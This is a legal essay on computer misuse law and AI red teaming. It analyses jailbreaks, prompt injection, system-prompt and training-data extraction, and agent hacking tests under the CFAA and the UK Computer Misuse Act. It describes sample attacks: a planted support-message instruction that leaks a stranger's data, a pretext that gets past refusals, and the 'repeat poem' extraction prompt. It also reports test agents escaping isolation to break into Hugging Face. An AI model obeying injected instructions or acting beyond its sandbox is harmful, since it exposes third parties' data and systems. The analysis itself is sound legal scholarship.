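# Computer misuse law, safe harbors and legal exposure for AI red teaming

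## AI red teaming and the basic law of computer misuse

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system, or having an AI system attack something else, to find flaws and dangerous abilities. Developers do it before they release a model, and outside researchers do it afterwards, sometimes without the developer's knowledge. Much of this work stays on computers the tester controls, but some of it reaches other people's machines, data or inboxes, where computer misuse law applies. This body of law, which is mostly criminal, covers using a computer without permission. The main federal statute in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which took its modern form in 1986. The main British statute is the Computer Misuse Act 1990 (CMA). Legislators wrote both with users of home computers and telephone lines in mind.

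### What red teamers test

The term "red teaming" comes from defence and computer security, as *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) recounts, and AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have since made the practice a regular part of evaluation. In security, a red team is a group that an organization has authorized to imitate an attacker against its own systems. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to outsiders who test released AI products with or without the company's consent. Much of the legal difficulty arises because these outsiders may be testing without permission.

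The label also covers very different activities. *Organization Matters* (2025) lists the search for cyber vulnerabilities, audits for discrimination and attempts to make a model produce harmful content, and finds the boundaries between them increasingly blurred. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of the practice as structured testing for flaws, usually in a controlled environment and with the developer's help, but reports no consensus in the field on what it includes. For legal purposes, what the tester did and to whose computer therefore matters far more than whether the exercise is called red teaming.

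One division does matter legally. In output testing, the tester sends a model text or images and examines what comes back. The usual tool is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its developer tried to prevent, such as explaining how to make a weapon. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes current practice for stopping once the harmful text appears and rarely measuring what that text lets a person do that a web search would not.

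Capability testing examines what the model can do, or enable someone to do. To find out whether a model can hack, testers set it up as an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. They give it a target with known weaknesses and see whether it breaks in. The target is normally in a sandbox, a set of test computers that the testers intend to keep isolated from everything else.

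Testing a plain chatbot's outputs involves only the servers that run it. In a hacking test, the agent performs acts that computer misuse law normally forbids, but they are lawful because the target belongs to the tester or to someone who has agreed to the test. If the test environment's isolation fails, the same commands can reach a computer whose owner has not agreed.

### Two statutes and one idea

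*Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), a primer for the US Congress, begins its history of the CFAA with *WarGames* (1983), a film in which a high-school student nearly starts a nuclear war after mistaking a military computer for a video game. President Reagan watched it at Camp David and, by one account, asked his advisers and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether such a thing could happen. In 1984 Congress passed a narrow first law covering national security information, financial information and government computers, but the Justice Department worried that it made prosecutions difficult. The 1986 rewrite added offences for damaging computers, trafficking in passwords and gaining access in order to defraud, and later amendments have widened the statute again. It now prohibits seven categories of conduct, though it does not use the word "hacking". Several of these categories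 concern a "protected computer", which courts have read to include any computer connected to the internet, and therefore nearly every outside machine a red teamer is likely to reach.

Britain got its computer misuse statute because a prosecution failed. Between October 1984 and January 1985 Stephen Gold and Robert Schifreen repeatedly entered Prestel, British Telecom's information service, with other people's identification numbers and passwords, mostly to show that they could. Prosecutors had no hacking offence to charge, so they charged forgery, arguing that entering those details created a false "instrument" inside the computer. A jury convicted both men, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions. It described the conduct as dishonestly gaining access by a trick, said that this "is not a criminal offence", and left any change to the legislature. The House of Lords agreed in *Regina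 -v- Stephen William Gold, and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988). Five days later a minister told the Commons that the government was waiting for the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament. By October 1989 the Commission had recommended new offences of unauthorized access and unauthorized modification, which a minister summarized in Hansard (1989).

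Michael Colvin, a backbench MP, turned the recommendations into a bill. He told the House that officials had verified 270 cases of computer misuse over five years, of which six reached court and three ended in a successful prosecution for fraud (Hansard, 1990). The bill became law on 29 June 1990, which the All Party Internet Group's *Revision of the Computer Misuse Act* (2004) called extremely rapid for legislation. The government announced in 2026 that it would rewrite the Act after years of complaints that the law hindered security research, according to The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul*.

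Both statutes depend on authorization, meaning permission to use a computer or data from whoever is entitled to control access to it. The UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* defines access as unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control it and does not have consent from anyone who is. The American statute, printed in the U.S. Code as *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers* (2015), refers to access "without authorization or exceeding authorized access". As Berris points out, it never defines "without authorization", and its definition of "exceeding authorized access" depends on that term.

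The basic access offence makes no exception for good motives in either country. MPs considered this in 1990. Some people argued that hackers perform a service by exposing weak systems. Colvin replied that a company wanting the service could authorize the hacker to test its system, and then there would be no crime. William Powell, a former criminal barrister who supported the bill, compared the public-spirited hacker to a burglar who claims to have been checking the locks, a comparison security researchers have disputed ever since.

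### How a case reaches court

Breaking a statute can lead to a criminal charge, which the state normally brings and which can end in prison or a fine. It can also lead to a civil suit, in which the person harmed asks a court for money or for an order to stop. The CFAA provides for both. The CMA creates only crimes, so a British owner who wants compensation has to sue under another law. The civil side of the CFAA matters even to someone who fears only prosecution, because most published decisions on the statute come from civil suits and courts give its words the same meaning in criminal cases. A ruling in a dispute between two companies can therefore determine what counts as a crime for a researcher with no connection to either.

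A crime usually depends on what the defendant knew, intended or disregarded, as well as what they did. Section 1 of the CMA, the basic access offence, requires that the person knew the access was unauthorized. Colvin called intent "the key element" and thought it wrong to criminalize people who were merely careless, or badly informed about the limits of their authority. Section 3 covers unauthorized acts that may impair a computer. The person must also know that the act is unauthorized, but need only be reckless about the impairment, meaning that they were aware of a serious and unjustified risk and went ahead anyway. People who run hacking tests with capable agents know that there are risks, so the distinction between carelessness and recklessness could matter a great deal to them.

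A person who commits the act with the required mental element may still not be convicted. They may have a defence, which is a ground on which the court must acquit, or prosecutors may use their discretion not to charge them. The US Justice Department used this discretion in 2022 when it said that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. It defined this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security.

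The department's definition fits a search for a software bug better than a test for racist answers. Longpre and colleagues, not the department, extend it to cover attempts to elicit any unwanted model behaviour. In McLaughlin's *Justice Department is being urged to protect researchers testing AI platforms*, Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs vulnerability-reporting programmes, similarly says that security research does not necessarily include research on bias or discrimination.

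Besides statutes, red teamers are subject to a company's terms of service, the contract a user accepts when opening an account. The terms normally incorporate a usage policy, and the company can close the account or sue if the user breaches them. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that company policies did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security.

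Other private rules invite testing. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report specified kinds of flaws. Congress told the Defense Department to create a bounty programme for AI models, but Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) note in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that it covers only security vulnerabilities, not unsafe model behaviour. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the custom of telling the owner about a flaw privately and allowing time to fix it before publishing. Many organizations set out their expectations, including limits on how outsiders may test, in a vulnerability disclosure policy.

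### Five test cases

Computer misuse law has little relevance when a tester owns the model, the machines and the data. The following five situations are harder because each involves something that belongs to someone else.

In case 1, a researcher jailbreaks a hosted chatbot against its terms of service, using an ordinary account and the normal chat window to prompt the model until it produces something it should have refused. The developer owns the model and owns or rents the servers, and no other user's data is involved. The developer is the obvious complainant, and could suspend the account, sue for breach of contract or take the matter to prosecutors. Suspension is a real prospect, since Longpre and colleagues report that companies have cut off researchers without warning or a chance to appeal.

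In the second case, a researcher uses prompt injection on a live product and sees another customer's data. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, so that the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. Suppose a shop offers an AI assistant that can look up orders. The researcher plants an instruction in a support message, and the assistant displays a stranger's name and address. The shop runs the product, a different company may supply the model, and a third may host the database. Any of these companies could object, as could the stranger, and a privacy regulator might investigate.

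In case 3, a company tests an agent's hacking ability and the agent reaches an outsider's computers. The company chose targets inside its own test environment, and nobody there picked the outsider or typed the commands that broke in. OpenAI's agents did something like this in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test environment belongs to the company or a contractor that built it, but the outside machines belong to an organization that may not know about the test. Complaints could come from that organization, from customers whose data it holds, and from public authorities wherever the machines or the people are.

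In Case 4, a researcher uses an AI agent to look for flaws in systems whose owners have not agreed. Here the researcher did choose the targets, perhaps the public websites of several hundred hospitals, and plans to report any flaws the agent finds. Each hospital controls its own system, often through a hosting company, and each could complain separately. The agent's developer might also object if its usage policy forbids such scanning. If the researcher had instead tested a copy of the websites' software installed at home, no hospital's computer would have been involved.

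In case 5, a test deceives real people, for example with AI-written phishing messages, which try to trick the reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful link. A team wants to know how persuasive a model is and sends the model's messages to office workers who do not know about the experiment. The mailboxes belong to an employer or an email provider, and any passwords that people type in give access to accounts that someone else controls. The recipients could complain, and so could an employer that had not agreed to the test or a bank whose name the messages used. The test may involve no unauthorized access, but criminal law can still apply. Berris notes that US prosecutors can use the wire fraud statute against electronic fraud in which nobody broke into a computer.

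### Three kinds of safe harbor

A safe harbor is any rule or promise that shields conduct from liability if the person keeps to stated conditions. A promise not to enforce is a statement by a prosecutor or company that it will not charge or sue researchers who follow its conditions. Examples are the Justice Department's 2022 policy and the commitment that Longpre and colleagues want from AI companies. A statutory defence is a provision in legislation that requires a court to acquit someone who would otherwise be guilty. *New Clause 18* (TheyWorkForYou, 2026), a British opposition proposal, would have made ministers review the need for a statutory defence covering legitimate cyber research. Prior permission is authorization that the system's owner, or a public authority with the power to give it, grants before the test begins, so access within its limits is authorized from the start.

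## What counts as access without authorization in the United States

The two kinds of CFAA offence testers are most likely to face are obtaining information from someone else's computer, under 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2), and damaging it, under § 1030(a)(5).

### The offences that concern testers

A person commits the information offence by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and thereby obtaining information from a protected computer. The information need not be secret or valuable, and the person need not copy it, since the Senate committee that reported on the 1986 bill wrote that observing data was enough. A "protected computer" includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, even one abroad if its use affects American commerce. To "exceed authorized access" means to access a computer with permission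 and use that access to obtain or alter information in it that one is "not entitled so to obtain or alter".

Paragraph (a)(5) concerns damage, which the statute defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems. Deleting a record and flooding a server with requests until it stops responding both count as damage. The paragraph's three offences differ mainly in what the defendant must have intended.

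| Provision | Conduct | Mental element | Longest prison term on a first conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and obtaining information | Intentional access | 1 year, or 5 years if the motive was profit, the aim was to further another crime or civil wrong, or the information was worth more than $5,000 |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, code, command or information that damages a protected computer without authorization | Knowing transmission and intent to damage | 1 year, or 10 years with a listed harm; more for serious injury or death |
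| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a protected computer without authorization and damaging it | Intentional access and recklessness about the damage | 1 year, or 5 years with a listed harm |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a protected computer without authorization and causing damage and loss | Intentional access only | 1 year |

The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 within a year, interference with someone's medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to ten or more protected computers within a year. Earlier convictions raise the maximum prison terms, and a court can impose a fine, a prison term, or both.

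Subparagraph (A) does not require unauthorized access, so a tester with a valid account who deliberately crashes a service can violate it if nobody authorized the crash. Subparagraphs (B) and (C) require access "without authorization" and omit "exceeding authorized access", so they do not cover someone who had permission to use the machine but entered a part of it that was off limits to them.

### Broken rules and bypassed barriers

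Judges have interpreted the undefined phrase "without authorization" in two competing ways. Under the rule-based reading, people lack authorization when they break the owner's conditions, whether in a staff handbook, a website's terms of service or a letter. Under the barrier-based reading, they lack it only when they get past a barrier, such as a password prompt or a file permission.

Suppose a dating site requires users to give their true age, and someone signs up, claims to be five years younger and looks at profiles. That person has broken a rule without bypassing any barrier. Under the rule-based reading, they may have committed a federal crime.

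Supporters of that reading compare computers to land, where a shopkeeper can bar a customer by telling them to leave and does not have to build a wall. They add that a dishonest employee with a valid login can do serious harm without bypassing any technical barrier. Opponents reply that terms of service are a poor basis for criminal law because few people read them and companies can rewrite them overnight. Federal appeals courts disagreed about this for more than a decade, and the Supreme Court passed up earlier chances to settle it, as the Georgetown law professor Ohm recounts in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*.

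### Revoked permission and forbidden research

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Power ran a website where people could see their accounts on several social networks in one place. In December 2008 it began a promotion in which Facebook users could click a button to let Power send their friends invitations through Facebook. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, and blocked its internet address. Power switched to other addresses and continued the promotion.

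The judges held that Power at first had at least arguable permission, because Facebook's users had given it. Once the letter ended that permission, Power was acting without authorization, whatever the users wanted. The judges compared this to someone asking a friend to fetch jewellery from a safe deposit box. If the friend arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun, the bank can refuse entry even though the owner agreed to the visit. The judges added that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself make access unauthorized. Power had ignored both the letter and the technical block, and the judges left unclear how much the result depended on each.

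*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) involved people whose work was much closer to AI red teaming. Two computer scientists wanted to test whether the algorithms on hiring websites discriminated by race or gender. They planned to create fictitious job seekers and employers, which the sites' terms prohibited, and they asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to rule that the First Amendment protected them from prosecution. Judge John Bates held that the plan would not violate the CFAA, because breaking a consumer website's terms does not make access unauthorized. He reasoned that otherwise any website operator could make conduct a crime by prohibiting it in its terms.

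An auditor who opens test accounts under false names can take some comfort from this, but a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. Bates also did not decide the constitutional question, so researchers still do not know whether the First Amendment would protect them if another judge read the statute more broadly.

### Van Buren and the gates

The Supreme Court took up the dispute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate in a law enforcement database for about $5,000 from a man who was working with the FBI. Van Buren used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work, and a jury convicted him of exceeding authorized access. The Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three.

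Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion relies heavily on the word "so" in the phrase "not entitled so to obtain". As the technology policy site Project DISCO explains, she took it to refer to the method just mentioned, which is using a computer one has permission to access. Van Buren was entitled to get licence plate records by that method, so his reason for getting this one did not matter. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought ordinary property law supported the opposite conclusion, since a valet's permission to park a car does not cover taking it for a joyride.

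Barrett also argued from the structure of the statute. In SCOTUSblog's account, she read "without authorization" as protecting whole computers from outside hackers, and "exceeds authorized access" as protecting particular information inside computers from people who are allowed in. Both require what she called a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter the system, or a given area within it.

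That sounds like the barrier-based reading, but in a footnote the Court left open whether only technology can close a gate or whether contracts and policies can too. Orin Kerr, a law professor at Berkeley whose work Barrett cited five times, had urged the Court to count only technological barriers, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*. The EFF, a digital rights group, reports his suggestion that the Court may have left the question open to secure a six-justice majority.

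Other parts of the opinion favour the technological answer. In the next footnote, the Court discussed authentication, and an analysis in Lawfare takes this to mean that the test may depend on whether a user presents credentials that open the gate. The Court also rejected a government argument that would have made liability depend on how a policy was worded. Prosecutors had distinguished a ban on using a database for private purposes, which they called a limit on access, from a ban on using information from the database for private purposes. The EFF infers that a company cannot easily create a gate by rewording its terms of service. This is a sound reading of *Van Buren*, but a lower court could still cite the footnote that left the question open to treat a clear contractual ban as a gate.

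### Public pages

The Ninth Circuit applied the new test the following year in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles with automated software and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. In 2017 LinkedIn told hiQ to stop and tried to block it, and hiQ sued for a court order preserving its access.

The judges reasoned that a page open to everyone has no gate, so nobody needs permission to view it and LinkedIn's letter could not revoke hiQ's permission. The decision is consistent with *Power Ventures* because the data in that case was behind Facebook's login. However, the judges did not finally decide whether hiQ had broken the law. hiQ was asking for a preliminary order, so it only had to raise serious questions about the merits.

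hiQ later lost on other grounds. The trial court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Fake profiles were also the researchers' method in *Sandvig*. A tester can therefore stay within the CFAA and still face an expensive contract claim.

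### When a user agrees and the platform refuses

AI agents complicate the question of authorization because they often act for a customer who has an account and wants the agent on the site, even though the site's owner doesn't want it there. Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity is the first in which a federal appeals court has dealt with that conflict under the CFAA.

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which has an optional AI assistant. When a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The browser on the user's computer exchanges data with Amazon. Before Comet launched, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Ropes & Gray report that Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would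 have let Amazon recognize and block it. Amazon tried to block the assistant by technical means and sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, then sued in November 2025.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. She relied on *Power Ventures* and found "strong evidence" of a CFAA violation, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, in her view, Amazon's refusal made the access unauthorized whether or not its customers had let the agents into their accounts. The Ninth Circuit paused her order about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

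Perplexity argued in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users". At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung raised an analogy less favourable to Perplexity, in which the user hands the company a key and the company goes in. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia.

The Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The judges found that only the user's browser, not Perplexity, communicated directly with Amazon's servers. They also found that Perplexity had not gained entry indirectly by using the assistant as its tool, because the user accessed Amazon with the assistant's help, and receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not amount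 to entry by Perplexity. Finally, they decided that the assistant itself could not be the intruder, because the statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which they took to mean a person and not a tool, however advanced.

They supported this with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that if Perplexity were liable, its users might be criminals too for helping it get in. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime statute, the CDAFA, failed for the same reason.

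Because the judges decided that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers, they did not need to decide whose permission counts. They distinguished *Power Ventures*, in which the earlier panel had assumed that Power itself accessed Facebook's servers and had focused on authorization. *Power Ventures* therefore remains good law in the western states. If a company's own servers connect to a platform on a customer's behalf after the platform has told the company to stop, the customer's consent probably does not protect the company.

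The outcome thus depends on where the traffic comes from. If two shopping agents looked identical to the customer and did the same things on Amazon, the one running in its developer's data centre would carry far more legal risk than the one running in the customer's browser. That is a strange place to draw the line in a hacking statute. The judges seem to have known that the line might not last, since they wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and limited the holding to the record before them.

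The users' own legal exposure is also unclear. Law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now take legal action against its customers, in comments on an article he published, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). Customers have valid accounts, and *Power Ventures* suggests that breaking the terms of use does not by itself make their access unauthorized. But a platform that told a customer to stop using an agent, and then blocked the customer's account, could argue that it had revoked permission just as Facebook did. The Ninth Circuit noted only that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

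The answer directly affects researchers. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which filed a brief together with the American Civil Liberties Union, points out that the tools journalists and academics use to study platforms often rely on volunteers lending access to their accounts. For example, a team studying how a recommendation algorithm treats teenagers might install a browser extension on volunteers' computers. After the August ruling, that design is legally safer than having the team's own server log in as the volunteers.

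Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The suit continues in the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals judges that its own servers contradicted. If the trial court finds facts different from those the appeals judges relied on, the CFAA question could arise again.

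The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon's store from it. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions the customers had agreed to. According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says the agent cannot see people's passwords. Such a notice reaches the user as well as the developer, so it could matter in a later argument about whether permission was revoked.

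### A borrowed password, a guessed address and an open page

Together, the cases suggest asking first whether the computer restricts access, then whether the visitor had credentials that granted it, and finally whether the owner had told that visitor to stay out.

A password restricts access, so whether a borrowed one gives authorization depends on who lent it. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a recruiter whose associates had left his former firm and then used a current employee's password to search its database. The firm had cancelled their own logins, and the employee had no power to restore their permission. A tester who tries passwords from a leaked list is in a worse position, because nobody lent them a password. The law is less clear when a volunteer lends a tester their consumer account. *Power Ventures* suggests that the volunteer's consent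 may be enough until the platform objects, but not afterwards if the tester's own computers make the connection.

Access through a guessed web address is harder to classify. In 2010 Daniel Spitler and Andrew Auernheimer discovered that an AT&T website would return an iPad owner's email address to anyone who requested a web address containing that iPad's serial number. Spitler wrote a program that tried many serial numbers and collected about 114,000 email addresses. A jury convicted Auernheimer under the CFAA, and a judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. In a footnote about New Jersey's similar law, the judges remarked that the trial had produced no evidence of a breached password or code barrier.

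On the barrier-based reading, changing a number in a web address does not bypass a barrier. No higher court has directly said so under the CFAA, and Auernheimer spent about a year in prison before his appeal succeeded. The argument is also weaker if the address contains a long random code that the owner sends only to the intended reader, because that code works much like a password.

Some pages are left open by mistake, and a visitor can reach them without using credentials or guessing an address. Suppose a clinic leaves a folder of scans on a server with no login, and a search engine lists it. There is no gate, so the reasoning in *hiQ* protects a person who clicks the link. However, LinkedIn's members had chosen to publish their profiles, while the clinic exposed the scans by mistake. A judge who cared about the owner's evident wishes might distinguish the cases on that ground, particularly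 if the visitor recognized the mistake and still downloaded the whole folder. Even so, a tester has a better defence here than after guessing an address, and a much better one than after using a borrowed password.

### Cases 2 and 4

In case 2 the researcher had permission to use the shop's AI assistant, so the likely charge is exceeding authorized access. A customer's login covers only that customer's orders, so the stranger's order is in an area outside the researcher's access. Reading the name and address on the screen counts as obtaining information. The researcher is therefore exposed under (a)(2) and would face up to a year in prison for a first offence without aggravating facts.

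The best defence depends on how the shop keeps its customers' records apart. If the database checks every request against the customer's login and the hidden instruction defeated that check, the researcher got past a closed gate. If instead the assistant can read every order and only a written instruction limits what it reveals, the researcher can argue that the shop had a policy but no gate. *Van Buren* left open whether a policy alone is enough to make access unauthorized. Whether tricking a model can itself count as bypassing a gate is a separate question. A researcher who opens two accounts and tries to make the assistant reveal one account's orders to the other avoids taking a stranger's data, and so has much less to defend.

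The Perplexity ruling does not help the researcher in Case 4. The judges treated the person directing the tool as the one who accesses the computer, and the researcher directed the agent at several hundred hospitals. The agent's developer is in a better position as long as the traffic comes from the researcher's machine, as it came from the user's machine in Perplexity's case. If the developer hosts the agent and its own servers contact the hospitals, it can no longer rely on that fact.

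The legal risk therefore depends more on what the agent does at each website than on the project as a whole. Reading public pages is the safest part, and under *hiQ* it probably remains lawful even after a hospital objects. Whether the agent may try unlisted addresses is uncertain, as it was in the AT&T case. Entering a factory-set password, or using a software flaw to skip the login page, passes a gate without permission, even if the researcher plans to report the flaw afterwards.

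Damage could make the case much more serious. If the agent reads only public pages and a fragile server crashes under the load, subparagraphs (B) and (C) do not apply on the reasoning in *hiQ*, because the access was not unauthorized. Subparagraph (A) applies only if the researcher intended to cause damage. Once the agent has passed a login, (C) covers any damage that also causes loss, even if the researcher took every care. If the researcher was reckless about the damage, (B) applies as well, and interfering with a patient's treatment or damaging ten hospital computers would raise the maximum sentence from one year to five.

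## Whether manipulating an AI model is hacking it

A person who jailbreaks a chatbot usually has a valid account, types into the ordinary text box and gets text back, so their right to use the service is not in dispute. A CFAA claim over a jailbreak therefore depends on treating the safeguard that the prompt defeated as a closed gate in the sense of *Van Buren*, protecting something the user had no right to reach.

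Before chatbots became popular, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) examined in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* whether fooling a machine-learning system with misleading input, without breaking into it, counts as hacking. Quartz's *A legal question for the AI age* described problems with both answers. If tricking is hacking, companies may have to defend their systems against it as they do against ordinary break-ins. If it is not, it is unclear who is responsible when an attacker crashes someone else's car by fooling its AI. Calo and colleagues asked the government to clarify what the statute covers and to exempt research aimed at improvement and accountability. They also argued that a company that fails to anticipate tricks is as irresponsible as one with poor security in general.

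Two years later, *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) concluded that attacking commercial machine-learning systems probably carried the same CFAA risk as other security testing. Courts then disagreed about whether breaking rules on computer use was enough to violate the CFAA, or whether a person had to bypass a technical barrier. *Van Buren* settled part of that disagreement in 2021, but the Court was thinking of files, folders and databases, and a language model does not divide neatly into such parts.

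### What stops a model from answering

Developers can train a model so that it tends to refuse certain requests. They can also add filters, separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. The company running the application can write a system prompt, a set of instructions that goes to the model with every conversation and that users normally cannot see. Albert, Penney and Kumar (2024), in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, follow a typical request through these layers. An input filter blocks forbidden requests, the application adds the system prompt to those that remain, the model writes an answer, and another filter checks it.

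These safeguards normally apply to all users alike. A chatbot refuses to give bomb instructions to any customer, whereas a password prompt keeps out everyone except the account holder. The safeguard therefore looks more like a limit on what the service will do than on who may use it. A developer could blur that difference by reserving a less restricted version of a model for vetted users. Someone who reached that version with another person's credentials would have gotten past a traditional access control.

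### The argument that a jailbreak is a crime

Kilovaty (2024), a law professor at the University of Arkansas, argues in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that jailbreaking can violate the CFAA's information offence. Kilovaty uses the term "prompt injection", which legal writers often apply to jailbreaks as well. The argument has four premises: the safeguard is a code-based gate, the prompt bypasses it, the user thereby obtains information from a protected computer, and the user does so intentionally.

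Intent is the easiest element to prove. In Kilovaty's example, a model refused to write a social media post encouraging drunk driving. Researchers then added a string of letters and symbols designed to manipulate the model, which nobody would type by accident, and it wrote the post.

The premise that the safeguard is a gate is much weaker. Kilovaty reasons that the test in *Van Buren* is whether code stops a user from doing something, and that every generative AI system has code separating permitted from forbidden content. But Kilovaty also cites Orin Kerr's view that code counts only if it is a "real barrier" and not a "speed bump", and admits that this distinction is hard to apply to AI. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) gives an example of a safeguard that is easy to get past. A model that refuses to write a password-cracking tool might agree if the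 user says they are teaching a cybersecurity class and need an example of an impermissible one. Trained refusals are also inconsistent, and it is hard to call one a barrier if an ordinary user can get past it by repeating the same request.

The system prompt is an even weaker candidate, because much of it is plain English. If an instruction such as "do not discuss competitors" were a gate, a company could create a federal crime by adding a sentence to a document its users never see. That would be worse than criminalizing violations of terms of service, which users can at least read. A filter is a better candidate because it is a separate program that blocks text outright, but it checks the content of a message, not whether the sender is allowed to use the system.

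To show that a prompt bypasses the safeguard, Kilovaty compares it with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a site passes whatever a visitor types into a search box to its database unchecked, the visitor can type an SQL command that makes the database reveal or delete records. Kerr considers SQL injection "unauthorized and illegal". Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* quotes one of Kerr's reasons, that it runs "contrary to the intended function of the web browser". In Kilovaty's view, both attacks make a system do something that its code normally restricts.

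The comparison to SQL injection works for some attacks on AI but not for others. SQL injection enters a database command in a field meant for something else, such as a product name, whereas a jailbreak enters instructions in a text box meant for instructions. SQL injection also typically exposes records that the site was keeping from the visitor, while a jailbreak may produce only newly generated text.

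That last difference also weakens the premise about information. Kilovaty thinks it matters little whether the information was already in a database or the model generated it. The ordinary meaning of "obtain" supports this, and courts have read the word broadly. But a user with an account can be guilty only of exceeding authorized access, which concerns information "in the computer". A model that writes a new phishing email has not retrieved it from anywhere. A prosecutor could reply that the model's training data contained the underlying knowledge, but it would be difficult to say which information the user took, or what it was worth. The information's value affects the maximum sentence, and Kilovaty notes that the statute has no separate category for information that is dangerous but not valuable.

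### Areas inside a model

Albert and colleagues test the same theory against the wording of *Van Buren*, under which a person exceeds authorized access by reaching "areas" of a computer that are off limits. A chatbot user clearly has access to the text box, but it is unclear whether the system prompt or the model behind the box is a separate area.

Albert and colleagues find support in the opinion for two answers. Some passages describe the offence almost physically, as entering a part of the computer. On that reading, a user who only sends prompts has entered nothing new. They compare the user to a thief who speaks through a closed door and fools someone inside into revealing a secret, which may be illegal for other reasons but is not breaking and entering. Other passages refer to obtaining information located in an area that is off limits, without requiring the person to go there. On that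 reading, the user may be liable for obtaining the information by any route, and even a simple safety filter might put it off limits.

They also suggest that liability would widen if a language model were just a more powerful database. But it could just as easily narrow, because if the whole model is one database and the customer has paid to query it, there is no further area to enter.

Albert and colleagues conclude that the case for liability is reasonable but not definitive. For a plain jailbreak, the narrow reading is stronger because the prompt reaches no one else's data and the safeguard does not check identity. The Ninth Circuit's use of the rule of lenity in the Perplexity case supports that reading, since "area" is ambiguous enough that a defendant should get the benefit of the doubt. A company can still call the conduct hacking, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it told a New York court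 that the *New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts". But OpenAI made that accusation while asking the court to dismiss the newspaper's claims in a copyright suit against it.

### Secrets, planted instructions and copied models

Extracting a system prompt is closer to an offence than a plain jailbreak. The text is stored on a computer, the operator keeps it from users, and it may be commercially valuable. The same is true of private training data that a model has memorized. Researchers have extracted such data from ChatGPT with prompts such as a request to repeat the word "poem" forever. In both cases the user obtains information that already existed, so the objection that the output is newly written text doesn't apply. The defence has to argue that the model provided the information through a channel the user was allowed to use.

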